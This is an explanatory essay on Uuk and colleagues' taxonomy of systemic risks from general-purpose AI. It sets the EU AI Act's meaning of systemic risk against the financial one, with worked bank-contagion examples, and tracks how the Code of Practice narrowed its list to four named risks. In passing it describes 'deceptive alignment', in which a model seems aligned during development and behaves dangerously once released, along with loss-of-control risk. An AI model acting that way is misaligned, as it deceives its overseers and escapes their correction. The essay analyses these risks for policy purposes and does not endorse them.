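# Uuk et al.'s taxonomy of systemic risks from general-purpose AI and its relation to financial regulation

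## What does "systemic risk" mean in finance and in the EU AI Act?

Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) reviewed 86 academic documents for *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* and sorted the large-scale risks they found into 13 categories. They also listed 50 factors that contribute to these risks. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, wrote the paper with seven co-authors and published it on 22 November 2024. General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and companies can build them into many other products.

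Economists use "systemic risk" to mean the risk that failures spread through linked institutions or markets until the whole financial system breaks down. In the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, the term means a large-scale risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose AI models. Uuk and colleagues adopt the Act's meaning and state that it differs from the financial one. Their taxonomy therefore includes risks that central bankers would not call systemic, such as harm to animals.

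### The financial meaning

The concept of systemic risk grew out of the bank runs of the Great Depression, but economists only formalized it in the 1980s and 1990s. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) traces its entry into policy to the Bank for International Settlements' *Report of the Committee on Interbank Netting Schemes* (1990), or Lamfalussy Report. (Kasirzadeh also co-wrote the taxonomy.) Netting lets banks that owe each other thousands of payments cancel them against one another and settle only the difference. In the report, central bankers from the Group of Ten countries defined systemic risk as the risk that one institution fails or runs short of cash, cannot pay what it owes on time, and causes the same problems at other institutions. They favored netting because it can cut the payments that banks must make by 80% or more, but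 they warned that netting among many banks at once can concentrate risk. If the members have agreed to share the losses from any default, a bank can lose money when a bank it never dealt with fails.

Thirteen years later, Kaufman and Scott (2003) gave one of the most cited definitions in *What Is Systemic Risk*. They used the term for the chance that a whole system fails, rather than just one piece of it, and identified its symptom as the parts moving together. In banking, that means many banks failing around the same time.

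Another well-known definition describes systemic risk by its mechanism, as the probability that an event sets off "successive losses along a chain" of institutions or markets. Hacker and colleagues credit this to Schwarcz, a law professor at Duke University, but Schwarcz's *Systemic Risk* (2008) quotes it from Kaufman's *Bank Failures, Systemic Risk, and Bank Regulation* (1996). Schwarcz's own definition adds that the chain of failures or heavy losses must make capital more expensive or scarcer. It covers markets as well as banks, because companies increasingly raise money by selling securities instead of borrowing from a bank. Schwarcz's example is Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that nearly failed in 1998. The US Federal Reserve brokered a settlement of the fund's debts because it feared that the fund's trading partners would all rush to close their positions at once and push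 prices down so far that some credit markets would stop working.

After the 2008 financial crisis, the EU defined systemic risk in law. *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010) set up the European Systemic Risk Board to oversee the stability of the financial system as a whole. The regulation originally defined systemic risk as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously harm the internal market and the real economy. A 2019 amendment added harm to the economies of individual member states. In both versions, the disruption starts in the financial system and then harms the wider economy.

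Finance has no single agreed definition of systemic risk, although Hacker and colleagues describe the term as well defined there. Kaufman and Scott found three different concepts in use. Schwarcz complained that definitions disagreed even about what starts the chain of events, and *Defining Systemic Risk Operationally*, a chapter published six years after Kaufman and Scott's article, still describes the term as "vague and amorphous". The definitions all involve a system with identifiable parts, and most also include a way for trouble to spread from one part to the next.

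### Contagion and common exposure

Contagion is the spread of failure from one institution to another through direct links such as loans. Common exposure is a weakness that many institutions share, so that one shock hits them at the same time even if they have no direct links.

Three hypothetical banks, A, B and C, each have equity of 5. Equity is the owners' money, which absorbs losses first, and a bank that loses all of it is insolvent. A defaults on the 8 it owes B. B recovers a quarter of the debt and loses the other 6, which is more than its equity, so B fails. B owes 8 to C, which also recovers only a quarter, so C loses 6 and fails even though it never lent to A.

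Now give each bank equity of 7. B still loses 6 but has 1 left, goes on paying C, and the chain stops there. In general, a default brings down the lender only if

amount lent × (1 − share recovered) > lender's equity.

More equity would stop the chain of failures, and so would a smaller loss on B's loan to A. With equity of only 5, B would survive if it recovered more than 37.5% of the loan, or if it had lent A less than about 6.7.

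Common exposure can cause banks to fail together even if they have never lent to each other. Suppose banks A, B and C have had no dealings with each other, but each has equity of 5 and holds 20 worth of the same mortgage bonds. If the bonds lose 30% of their value, each bank loses 6 on the same day, which is more than its equity, and all three fail. A supervisor who had mapped only the loans between them would have missed this risk.

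Fear also spreads trouble among banks that share weaknesses. Kaufman and Scott describe how, when one bank takes a large loss, depositors and lenders pull their money out of banks with similar holdings before they know which ones are sound. A solvent bank can then run short of cash, at least until its creditors work out which banks are exposed.

Kaufman and Scott found little evidence that American banks fail in chain reactions, the popular picture of systemic risk. When Continental Illinois, the country's seventh-largest bank, failed in 1984, nearly 2,300 other banks had deposits in it or had lent it money. Congressional staff calculated that none of those banks would have become insolvent if they had lost ten cents on the dollar, and that 27 would have if they had lost 60 cents, more than ten times the actual loss. The economist Craig Furfine used data from early 1998 to simulate the failure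 of the largest borrower in the market for overnight loans between banks. Even if lenders lost 40% of their money, only two to six other banks would have failed, with less than 1% of all bank assets. Kaufman and Scott concluded that problems did spread from bank to bank, but almost only to banks with similar holdings, and they judged common shocks to be more frequent than chain reactions.

It is harder to tell how much contagion contributed to bank failures in the Great Depression. In studies Schwarcz cites, Gary Richardson attributes between a third and a half of the failures to contagion and chains of illiquidity, while Charles Calomiris and Joseph Mason mostly blame the banks' own weaknesses. All of this work predates the worst of the 2008 crisis, so it cannot show how much contagion a more tightly linked system would produce.

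### The AI Act's definition, piece by piece

The definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) of the AI Act starts from what a model can do and does not involve a chain of institutions. A risk must meet all three elements of the definition.

First, the risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models, so the threshold rises whenever a developer releases a more capable model. If "specific" meant "present only in the most advanced models", hardly any risk would qualify, because older models can already do most of the same harms to a small degree. Hacker and colleagues conclude that the reading most likely to prevail is that a risk counts if the most advanced models raise it well above the level of older ones. Help with building a biological weapon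 can count on this reading, even though weaker models also give some help.

The second element is a significant impact on the Union market. That impact can come from the model's reach or from its harmful effects on people's health and safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The effects may be actual or "reasonably foreseeable", so regulators need not wait for the harm to happen. The mention of the market looks odd next to fundamental rights, but it may be there because the EU passed the Act under its power to harmonise the internal market.

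Finally, the risk must be able to spread at scale across the value chain, the line of companies that runs from a model's developer, through the firms that build products on the model, to their customers. This element is the closest to finance, and it resembles common exposure more than contagion. If a model has a flaw, the products that depend on it can all have the flaw at once, without passing it to one another. Legislators did include a domino effect, but in Recital 110, one of the explanatory passages that precede the articles. The recital's list of risks ends with an event that starts a chain reaction and harms up to an entire city, field of activity or community.

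Article 51 puts a model in the systemic-risk class if evaluations show that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can make that decision on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, and it can consider factors such as the model's size, training data, autonomy and number of users. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its developer has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on decimal numbers) to train it. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would reach that total in under twelve days.

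The developer of such a model must notify the Commission, but may argue that the model poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. Article 51 appears to make high-impact capabilities sufficient for classification. Hacker and colleagues argue that the model must also pose a systemic risk as defined in Article 3(65), because otherwise a frontier model with nearly perfect safeguards would still be classified as posing one. Carey (2025) points out in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the classification is binary, which is true on either reading.

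Article 55 gives developers of models in the class further duties, beyond the documentation and copyright duties that apply to general-purpose models more widely. They must evaluate the model, including by having testers try to make it misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate the systemic risks it may pose at EU level, track and report serious incidents and any corrective measures, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 gives the details. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to enforce these rules, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

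The EU amended the Act in July 2026. According to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an online edition of the amending law, the amendment postpones the duties for high-risk AI systems, bans systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material, and simplifies paperwork for smaller companies. The summary lists no change to the systemic-risk rules. The 10^25 threshold is the part of those rules most likely to change. The Commission can revise it through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that does not reopen the law itself, and Hacker and colleagues say the threshold is already under scrutiny for revision.

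### How the category got into the law

The Commission's original proposal of 2021 had no such category. It regulated uses of AI, banning a few and setting strict rules for high-risk ones. Developers of the underlying models had few duties beyond cooperating with the companies that used them. OpenAI released ChatGPT days before the member states' governments adopted their negotiating position on 6 December 2022, and by January ChatGPT had more than 100 million users. The European Parliament responded in June 2023 with a position that put duties directly on model developers. Whether to impose such duties at all became one of the most contentious and heavily lobbied questions of the talks.

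Negotiators reached a deal on the AI Act on 8 December 2023. A month later, Kutterer (2024) analysed a leaked draft in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* and found that it added a new category, systemic risk, to the existing ones. The training threshold was also added late. Negotiators considered values from 10^21 to 10^26 before settling on 10^25. In July 2023, researchers had suggested 10^26 as a simple cut-off for models that might be dangerous. Kutterer found it unclear how the lower number related to that suggestion, or whether "dangerous" and "high-impact" capabilities were the same thing.

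Much of the design of the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models came from the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms. That law gives all platforms basic duties. Very large ones, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", which the law lists but does not define, such as the spread of illegal content or damage to elections. The AI Act has the same two tiers, with transparency duties for general-purpose models and heavier duties for the most capable. The developer's right to contest the classification resembles a procedure in another platform law, the Digital Markets Act. The AI Act's rules therefore draw more directly on platform law, where "systemic risk" already meant broad harm to society, than on banking regulation.

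Legislators copied only part of the platform rules. The heavier tier for platforms depends on the number of users, whereas the one for AI depends on capability, with training computation as a proxy. Hacker and colleagues also point out that harm on a platform spreads from user to user, while the AI Act deals with harm that passes from a model into the services that companies build on it.

### Inside the system, or between a model and society

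Carey distinguishes the two meanings by where the risk arises. Financial systemic risk arises inside the system, from the ways institutions and markets depend on one another. Systemic risk under the AI Act can also arise inside a system, such as a train network or air traffic control, but much of it comes from a model's interaction with the society around it. Carey's examples of this include the erosion of democratic processes and the reinforcement of inequality.

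Financial crises often start with a shock from outside the financial system. Long-Term Capital Management, for example, got into trouble after Russia defaulted on its bonds, and one of the three concepts of systemic risk that Kaufman and Scott list is a big shock that hits most of the economy. But the damage spreads through features of the financial system itself, such as thin equity, large loans to one borrower and banks holding the same bonds. A regulator with good data can map that system and work out whether a given loss will spread, as with the three banks above. Nobody has a comparable map of "society as a whole". Carey wrote in August 2025 that financial crises are also well documented, while the systemic risks of AI models remain speculative and diffuse.

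The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review by an international group of experts, uses the term in a third way, for risks that come from the widespread deployment of AI, such as labour market disruption, rather than from malicious use or malfunction. The risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon can therefore be systemic under the AI Act but count as a malicious-use risk in that report.

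## How was the taxonomy made, and how much of it comes from finance?

Uuk and colleagues wanted to know how academic writers describe the systemic risks of AI. They searched Web of Science and Scopus, which cover most academic fields, and MyHein, part of the legal database HeinOnline. In May 2024 they tested two kinds of search. A loose search looked for documents that mention artificial intelligence and also contain a word like "systemic" or "catastrophic" and a word like "risk" or "harm". A strict search required exact phrases, such as "systemic risk" or "existential harm". Three reviewers judged a sample of the results by title, newest first, to avoid relying on each database's own ranking. They found 64 of 478 titles relevant (13.4%) in the loose search and 143 of 576 (24.8%) in the strict one, so the team chose the strict search.

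The full search found 1,781 documents, or 1,452 without duplicates. Three researchers independently screened every title and abstract, settled their disagreements by discussion, and kept 112. They then checked those 112 more thoroughly and dropped 26, which left 86. The reviewers judged that 16 of the 26 did not discuss or describe risks and that four did not discuss large-scale ones. Three were not about AI, one was not academic, and the team could not find the full text of the other two. Some of these decisions look odd, such as dropping *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* because it "did not discuss risks".

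The 24.8% figure measures how much of the search's output was relevant, but not how much relevant work the search missed. The team took its search phrases partly from the AI Act and partly from eight works on large-scale harm from AI, and those eight works provide a rough check on what was missed. Only one of them, Smuha's *Beyond the Individual* (2021), is among the 86 documents. The other seven, which include *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), are all preprints or think-tank reports. The eligibility rules allowed such works, so the most likely explanation is that the three databases don't index many of them.

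The 86 documents are also older and broader than the paper's title suggests. Fifty-two date from 2022 or earlier, and nearly all of those were written before ChatGPT made general-purpose models widely known. One of the 86 is about the danger of finding an alien AI while searching for extraterrestrial life. Nineteen have "existential", "X-risk" or a form of "catastrophic" in their titles, while only four have "systemic risk".

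### The 13 categories

Uuk et al. describe a method called thematic analysis, in which researchers label passages of text and group the labels into themes. However, the published categories come from a quicker "rapid review", in which they went through the documents and noted the risks and causes they found. They used the AI Act to guide the sorting. Recital 110 of the Act gives examples of systemic risks, such as major accidents, and factors that influence them, such as a model's autonomy and its access to tools. Uuk et al. divided these examples into risks and sources of risk and worked from there. Some of the agreement between the taxonomy and the Act therefore results from this method and is not independent support for the Act's list.

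Uuk et al. did not judge whether any of the risks is plausible. They call the taxonomy purely descriptive and list the categories alphabetically, so their order does not indicate severity.

| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Control | AI acts against human interests because its goals are wrong or people lose control of it |
| Democracy | Democratic processes weaken and people lose trust in institutions |
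| Discrimination | AI creates or worsens bias and inequality on a large scale |
| Economy | Job losses, unequal wealth, exploitation of workers, instability in the financial system |
| Environment | Climate damage and pollution |
| Fundamental rights | Large-scale violations of human rights and freedoms |
| Governance | AI is too complex and changes too fast to govern well, so oversight fails |
| Harms to non-humans | Large-scale harm to animals, and the development of AI that can suffer |
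| Information | Large-scale influence on how people communicate and form beliefs |
| Irreversible change | Lasting damage to social structures, culture and relationships |
| Power | Those who control AI gain concentrated military, economic or political power |
| Security | Cyberwarfare, arms races and geopolitical instability |
| Warfare | AI amplifies the effects or the failures of nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological weapons |

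### The 50 sources

A source of risk is a cause, and a risk is the harm that may follow. For example, the high energy use of training large models is a source, and the resulting climate damage is a risk. One source can contribute to several risks. An AI that is good at persuasion could distort elections, spread false beliefs and strengthen whoever controls it.

Uuk and colleagues list the sources alphabetically, without grouping them or linking them to the 13 categories. Most sources fit into four groups. The largest group is technical and covers what models can do and how they fail. It includes the ability to make pathogens more lethal, biased training data, opaque networks, and "deceptive alignment", where a model seems to share human goals during development but behaves dangerously after release.

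Market sources come from how companies develop and sell AI. Competitive pressure can lead developers to neglect safety, a few winners can take most of the gains, and customers can become dependent on one provider. Algorithmic monoculture, the use of the same or similar models by many organisations, is also a market source.

Governance sources of risk make harm hard to notice or stop. Regulation falls behind development, harm shows up too slowly or subtly to measure, and when many companies contribute to a product, it is hard to tell which one is responsible.

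The smallest group is human reliance. People trust AI outputs without checking them (automation bias), let AI make decisions with little oversight, and choose to depend on it in critical sectors such as finance and healthcare. A handful of sources, such as access by terrorists and rivalry between states, fit none of the four groups.

### Problems with the scheme

The most serious gap is that Uuk and colleagues don't report how many documents support each category, so readers can't tell whether "Harms to non-humans" is based on one paper or thirty. The appendix prints quotations as evidence for the types of risk, but almost all concern control or democracy, the first two of the thirteen categories in alphabetical order.

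The quotations about sources are just as lopsided, with 15 of the 38 coming from Smuha's article, which argues that the law overlooks harm to society because it focuses on harm to individuals. In their abstract, Uuk and colleagues name three key sources of systemic risk: knowledge gaps, challenges in recognising harm, and the unpredictable course of AI development. Smuha discusses the first two at length. Both may well be important, but much of the printed support for them comes from this one article, and a reader could easily assume that they emerged as a finding from all 86 documents.

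Fifty is also an overcount, because some entries nearly repeat others. "Ability to persuade" and "Widespread use of persuasion tools" are almost the same, as are "AI objectives misaligned with human intentions" and "Indifference to human values". Two entries cover unclear responsibility, and two cover AI replacing human workers. Merging these four pairs would leave 46. At least one label also doesn't match its description. "Limitations in model generative accuracy" is about deepfakes, which are dangerous because they are so realistic.

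Some categories are not really kinds of harm. "Irreversible change" describes how long a harm lasts, and any of the others could be irreversible. "Governance" is more of a cause, because a failure of oversight hurts people only when it lets something else go wrong. Its description is also nearly the same as that of a source of risk called "Rapid development outpacing regulation".

Other researchers have had trouble with the same boundary. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database of AI risks from many published frameworks, classifies each risk by both its cause and its area of harm. Even so, its *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* lists "Governance failure" as an area of harm, along with "Competitive dynamics", which Uuk and colleagues treat as a source. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) found that 41% of the governance failures in the database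 arise before anyone deploys the AI system, compared with 13% of all risks. We would expect this difference if governance failure mostly creates the conditions for other harms.

Uuk and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. They searched few databases, chose their keywords after a brief, unstructured look at the literature, and used subjective judgement when screening documents, many of which had not been peer reviewed. They expected a fuller review to reveal more risks and sources and to clarify the concepts.

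### Later versions and the AI Risk Repository

In November 2024, Uuk and colleagues called their paper a first version, said that more thorough coding was under way, and promised several rounds of refinement. That fuller review does not seem to have appeared, and the preprint listing shows only the original submission, dated 24 November. Researchers still use the original version. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (2026), for example, includes it in a comparison of AI risk taxonomies.

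The taxonomy is number 61 of the 65 documents in the April 2025 version of the MIT AI Risk Repository. It was not among the 13 frameworks in the repository's *Repository Updates* (2024). Slattery and colleagues found that it touches all seven of the repository's domains and covers 17 of its 24 subdomains, while the median document covers eight. They found nothing in it on toxic content, leaks of private data or fraud. These omissions make sense for a list of large-scale risks, since those harms mostly affect one person at a time.

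Inclusion in the database is weak evidence of quality. The repository collects frameworks that meet its criteria but doesn't test whether their risks are real, and since its second version a single author has extracted and coded the risks from each new framework. The two projects also share people, as Risto Uuk and Peter Slattery co-wrote both the taxonomy paper and the latest account of the database, *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026). The database then held 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks.

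### Six documents on finance

About six of the 86 documents, or 7%, are about finance. Three are by American law professors: William Magnuson's *Artificial Financial Intelligence* (2020), Tom Lin's *Artificial Intelligence, Finance, and the Law* (2019) and Gina-Gail Fletcher's *Deterring Algorithmic Manipulation* (2021). A fourth, *Comparing minds and machines* (2021) by Buckmann, Haldane and Hüser, is about financial stability. The remaining two, by Danielsson and colleagues and by Keller and colleagues, deal most directly with systemic risk in the financial sense. The count is approximate because a few other documents are closely related to finance, such as an article on AI and the economic security of states. A paper on the International Monetary Fund's view of generative AI in finance reached the last round, but the reviewers dropped it as non-academic.

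The small share is a poor measure of how much economists have written on the subject, because every search required "artificial intelligence", "artificial general intelligence" or "general purpose AI". The searches would have missed a paper that mentioned only "algorithmic trading" or "machine learning".

Danielsson, Macrae and Uthemann (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, argue that AI will help banks and their supervisors manage risk but can also destabilise the financial system. One reason is procyclicality, the tendency of finance to exaggerate booms and busts. If many firms' AI systems learn from similar data and reach similar conclusions, they will buy and sell together. Another reason is that crises are rare and differ from each other, so an AI can learn little about the next one from past data. They also worry that an AI that does well in calm times may be trusted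 with decisions that it handles badly in a crisis. Finally, someone who uses AI to exploit the system needs to find only one weak point, while the authorities have to watch all of it.

Keller, Martins Pereira and Lucas Pires (2024), in *The European Union's Approach to Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that the proposed AI Act would not have dealt with such dangers, because its central notion of "high risk" left out systemic risk in finance. They start from two dimensions of that risk. The cross-sectional dimension is how risk is spread across the system at a given moment, through common exposures and links between firms. The time dimension is how risk builds up over the years, as firms take too many chances in a boom and become too cautious in a bust.

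Most of their argument about links between firms concerns suppliers. Banks and other financial firms mostly buy their AI from a few technology companies. If a cyberattack or technical fault stops a major provider, many of its customers lose the service at once. They may also be unable to switch providers, because no other company offers a substitute or the systems don't work together. Amazon and Microsoft sell both AI services and the cloud computing those services run on, which concentrates the risk further.

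Financial authorities judge how important an institution is to the system by its size, its links to others and how easily others could replace it. Keller and colleagues argue that a dominant AI provider could count as systemically important because of its links and the lack of substitutes. But the authorities apply that label almost only to banks, insurers and market infrastructure such as payment systems. AI providers often fall outside the rules that keep financial firms sound, and supervisors have incomplete data on which firms depend on which provider.

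Firms that manage risk with similar models also have a common exposure, so one event can catch them all out.

Keller and colleagues argued that existing financial rules do not already cover the risk the Act omits, and that the importance of other AI risks does not justify the omission. They wanted a broader definition of "high risk" and stronger tools for financial authorities.

Their chapter covers events only up to February 2023, before negotiators added systemic risk to the Act, so their criticism applies to a draft. The final text only partly addresses that criticism. Recital 110 mentions economic security and disruptions of critical sectors, which could include a financial crisis, but the Act's definition of systemic risk does not refer to the financial system.

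### Sources that resemble financial ideas

Uuk and colleagues mention instability in the financial system once in their 13 categories, under "Economy". Three of their 50 sources of risk refer to finance directly. "Trading capabilities" is about AI making markets more volatile, "Pattern recognition capability" is about AI inflating financial bubbles, and the entry on reliance in critical sectors gives finance as an example. The last entry includes the phrase "size, speed, interconnectivity, and complexity", and Lin's article discusses the same four things in nearly the same words.

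Five more entries resemble financial ideas without mentioning finance. "Risks from network interconnectivity" describes problems that spread from one part of a network to the rest, much like financial contagion. "Algorithmic monoculture" is a form of common exposure. "Centralized platforms deployed at scale" can fail for all their users at once, and "Dependency on providers" is close to what Keller and colleagues call lock-in. "High-speed AI operations" concerns errors that happen too fast for people to correct, which is also a common worry about automated trading.

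However, a similarity to ideas in finance doesn't prove that the taxonomy took them from there. The only quotation in the appendix about centralised platforms comes from an article on farming, which raises the concern that an attack on a few common machine-learning platforms could do disproportionate harm. Anyone who studies systems in which many users depend on the same few parts is likely to arrive at similar ideas, even without reading about banks.

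### Slow harm and sudden failure

In their conclusion, Uuk and colleagues move further away from finance. They write that systemic risks from AI are usually cumulative, seldom have a single source, and resemble climate change more than sudden events. On this view, a bank run is a poor model for most of the risks they list. Democracies, for example, would lose trust gradually.

This describes some categories well, such as environment, discrimination and information, but fits others badly. An engineered pathogen or a cyberattack can do enormous harm in a short time, and the source about interconnected networks is explicitly about cascades. Uuk et al. published no counts, so "usually" is their overall impression of the literature. Smuha's article makes much the same point about harm to society and may have shaped that impression.

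The contrast with finance is also less sharp than it looks, because Keller and colleagues' time dimension is a slow process in which firms take on hidden, underpriced risks for years and then suffer sudden losses. Some AI risks could develop the same way. For example, companies might gradually come to depend on one model, with no visible harm until it fails. In their introduction, Uuk and colleagues cite a similar scenario by their co-author Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which several accumulating risks converge and destabilise society.

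## Which of the taxonomy's risks did the EU's rules take up?

The AI Act called for compliance guidance by May 2025 and a list of systemic risks and their sources, and Uuk and colleagues offered their 13 risk categories to help EU regulators produce them. The guidance became the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted with comments from companies, academics and campaign groups. The European Commission released the final version on 10 July 2025 (CSET, 2025). Companies that sign the Code must deal with four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, loss of control, cyber offence, and harmful manipulation. Two of the 13 categories match these risks closely, three match partly, and eight are not on the list.

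### From six risks to four

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) listed six risks: early versions of the final four, large-scale illegal discrimination, and the use of AI to automate AI research, which could speed up development in unpredictable ways. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) merged automated research into "loss of human oversight", leaving five. The third draft, from March 2025, dropped discrimination from the main list. Carey points out that it included risks to fundamental rights only on a secondary list for companies to consider.

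In the table, "optional" marks risks that the first draft gave as examples of what else companies might look for.

| Category in the taxonomy | First draft (November 2024) | The four named risks (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Loss of control, automated AI research | Loss of control |
| Warfare | CBRN weapons | CBRN weapons |
| Security | Partly: cyber offence | Partly: cyber offence |
| Information | Partly: persuasion and manipulation | Partly: harmful manipulation |
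| Democracy | Partly: persuasion and manipulation | Partly: harmful manipulation |
| Discrimination | Large-scale discrimination | No |
| Economy | Optional | No |
| Environment | Optional | No |
| Fundamental rights | Optional | No |
| Governance | No | No |
| Harms to non-humans | No | No |
| Irreversible change | No | No |
| Power | No | No |

The partial matches leave out a lot. The taxonomy's "security" category includes arms races and geopolitical instability, which have little to do with whether a model can hack. Its "democracy" category includes a slow loss of trust in institutions, which can happen without a manipulation campaign.

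In the Code, irreversibility is a reason to treat a risk as systemic, rather than a separate risk. That seems better, since almost any kind of harm can be irreversible.

### The second route

Companies can't simply ignore the eight missing categories. The final Code also requires them to consider five broad types of risk: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society in general. They must then decide whether their model poses any further systemic risks of these types. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, mentions major accidents, threats to critical sectors and harm to democratic processes among the Code's examples. Hacker and colleagues note that the Code also includes environmental harm.

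A risk that a company finds this way counts as systemic only if it meets all three elements of the Act's definition. The Code also lists characteristics that strengthen the case for treating a risk as systemic, such as harm that develops quickly, is hard to undo, or can be caused by only a few people.

Suppose a company finds that its model ranks job applicants with foreign names lower. The company has to consider whether this is a systemic risk, but it may conclude that it isn't, perhaps because older models do the same. However, it must treat cyber offence as a systemic risk, because the Code classifies it as one in advance.

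The second route is stronger than its equivalent in the first draft, under which companies "may" identify further risks. The list of named risks got shorter, but companies now have to consider others. It is unclear how seriously they will take this requirement. The *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, is a sample of the risk policy that companies write under the Code. It treats the four named risks as the primary categories and adds a general step for finding others. Hacker and colleagues doubt that discrimination or environmental harm will get much attention under the second route.

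### Did the drafters use the taxonomy?

There is no direct evidence that the EU's rules took up any of the taxonomy's risks. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) dates the code's first draft to 14 November 2024, eight days before the date on the taxonomy. The published paper therefore can't have shaped the six risks in the first draft. It could have influenced the second draft, released on 19 December, because the first draft was open for comments until 28 November.

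In the second draft, the drafters wrote that one consideration in choosing risks was whether major international frameworks recognised them. They named four such documents, including an interim scientific report on AI safety and an OECD paper on future AI risks, but not the taxonomy. They also wrote that the "evolving literature on AI governance" had informed them, but that phrase is too broad to show whether they used the taxonomy.

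One change may reflect the taxonomy's influence. The first draft did not mention animals, but the second added "non-human welfare" to the further risks that companies should consider. Four weeks earlier, Uuk and colleagues had published their taxonomy, which includes a category for harms to non-humans. However, the drafters had also received 354 responses to the first draft, and any of these could have prompted the addition.

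A simpler explanation for the rest of the overlap is that the drafters and Uuk et al. both started from Recital 110 of the AI Act. The recital mentions loss of control, CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, models that train other models, discrimination and disinformation, which is nearly the first draft's list. Uuk et al. used the same recital to sort their categories, so the two groups would have agreed on a good deal even without reading each other's work.

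The Code and the taxonomy are also linked through Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University, who was a vice-chair for the Code and co-wrote *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024), a companion survey to the taxonomy. But Bommasani belonged to the working group on transparency and copyright, not the one on risk assessment, and a footnote in the survey describes the two roles as entirely unrelated.

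### The case for a short list

Uuk and colleagues set out only to describe what academics write about, so their taxonomy would make a poor list of legal duties. A company that signs the Code has to act on every risk the Code lists.

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* shows how much work that could be. For each risk, a company had to define levels of severity, including one it would consider unacceptable, explain which safeguards it would use at each level, and estimate when its models would reach each one. This is hard but possible for cyber offence, because testers can check whether a model finds and exploits software flaws. It is difficult to imagine how a company would do the same for "irreversible change".

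The drafters therefore asked whether a developer could assess a risk, and whether anyone had shown how to assess at least part of it. A developer can measure how persuasive its model is, but it can't measure before release whether people will trust their parliament less in ten years.

Cost also affected which risks the rules took up. Hacker and colleagues describe considerable tension in the negotiations over whether to focus on extreme dangers or give equal weight to other risks, such as those to fundamental rights. These other risks may be more likely to harm people now, but including them would have made companies' costs harder to predict.

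The best argument for a short list is the law's requirement that a systemic risk be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Whether a model can help someone design a pathogen depends largely on the model, and its developer is well placed to address that risk. Job losses and concentrated power depend much more on who owns AI, how many firms adopt it and what governments do in response, so a developer would have little influence over either even if it tested its model perfectly.

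These arguments justify leaving out governance and irreversible change, and probably power too. The case for leaving out discrimination is weaker. In December 2024 the drafters still listed it among their five risks, which they had chosen with measurability in mind, so they presumably thought companies could assess it.

The drafters may have taken discrimination off the main list because they read the law more strictly. CDT (2024), a digital rights group, had asked them to broaden the discrimination risk in the first draft and considered the term "large-scale" unnecessary. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) objects that the third draft covered only risks that come strictly from high-impact capabilities, although advanced models also make old risks worse through the scale of their use.

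### Does large-scale discrimination pass the legal test?

Hacker and colleagues work through the Act's definition and conclude that large-scale discrimination is a systemic risk.

Discrimination easily meets the requirement that a risk can spread at scale. If a model is biased against a group, the hiring, lending and insurance products that companies build on it can all inherit the bias.

The requirement of a significant impact on the EU market is not much harder to meet, because biased AI causes economic harm as well as violating rights. Biased hiring software keeps employers from finding the best workers, and biased credit scoring cuts people off from loans.

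It is difficult to show that the risk is specific to the most advanced models. Hacker and colleagues think the prevailing reading will require these models to raise the risk well above the level of older ones, and the evidence on this is mixed. Training with human or AI feedback can reduce open bias in larger models. But implicit bias, which shows up in associations rather than openly prejudiced statements, seems to increase with size in the Llama and GPT model families. The models tested are no longer the most advanced, and the requirement concerns how today's most advanced models compare with older ones.

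Hacker and colleagues add that people use advanced models more widely and trust them more, so the same amount of bias does more damage. This is probably true, but it is a weak legal argument because it concerns a model's reach, while the Act requires the risk to be specific to the model's capabilities. If wide use were enough, nearly any harm from a popular model would qualify. The evidence on implicit bias supports their conclusion better, but it would need to hold up in newer models.

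Hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact, are even less likely to pass. Hacker and colleagues cite rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for its successor, GPT-4. If better models make fewer errors, the risk is hardly specific to the best ones, unless people believe the remaining errors more readily because they sound more convincing. Environmental damage is more likely to pass, since larger models generally need more computation and energy. The test can therefore exclude hallucinations, which developers work on every day, while including environmental damage, which no company can solve alone.

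### Too narrow or too vague?

Hacker and colleagues argue that results like these show the definition is wrong. They object first to its link to the "most advanced" models. Less advanced image generators have produced fake nude pictures of real people, and old AI systems in banks cause recurring failures. The link also means that when a better model comes out, an older one can lose its systemic-risk status even though it is as dangerous as before.

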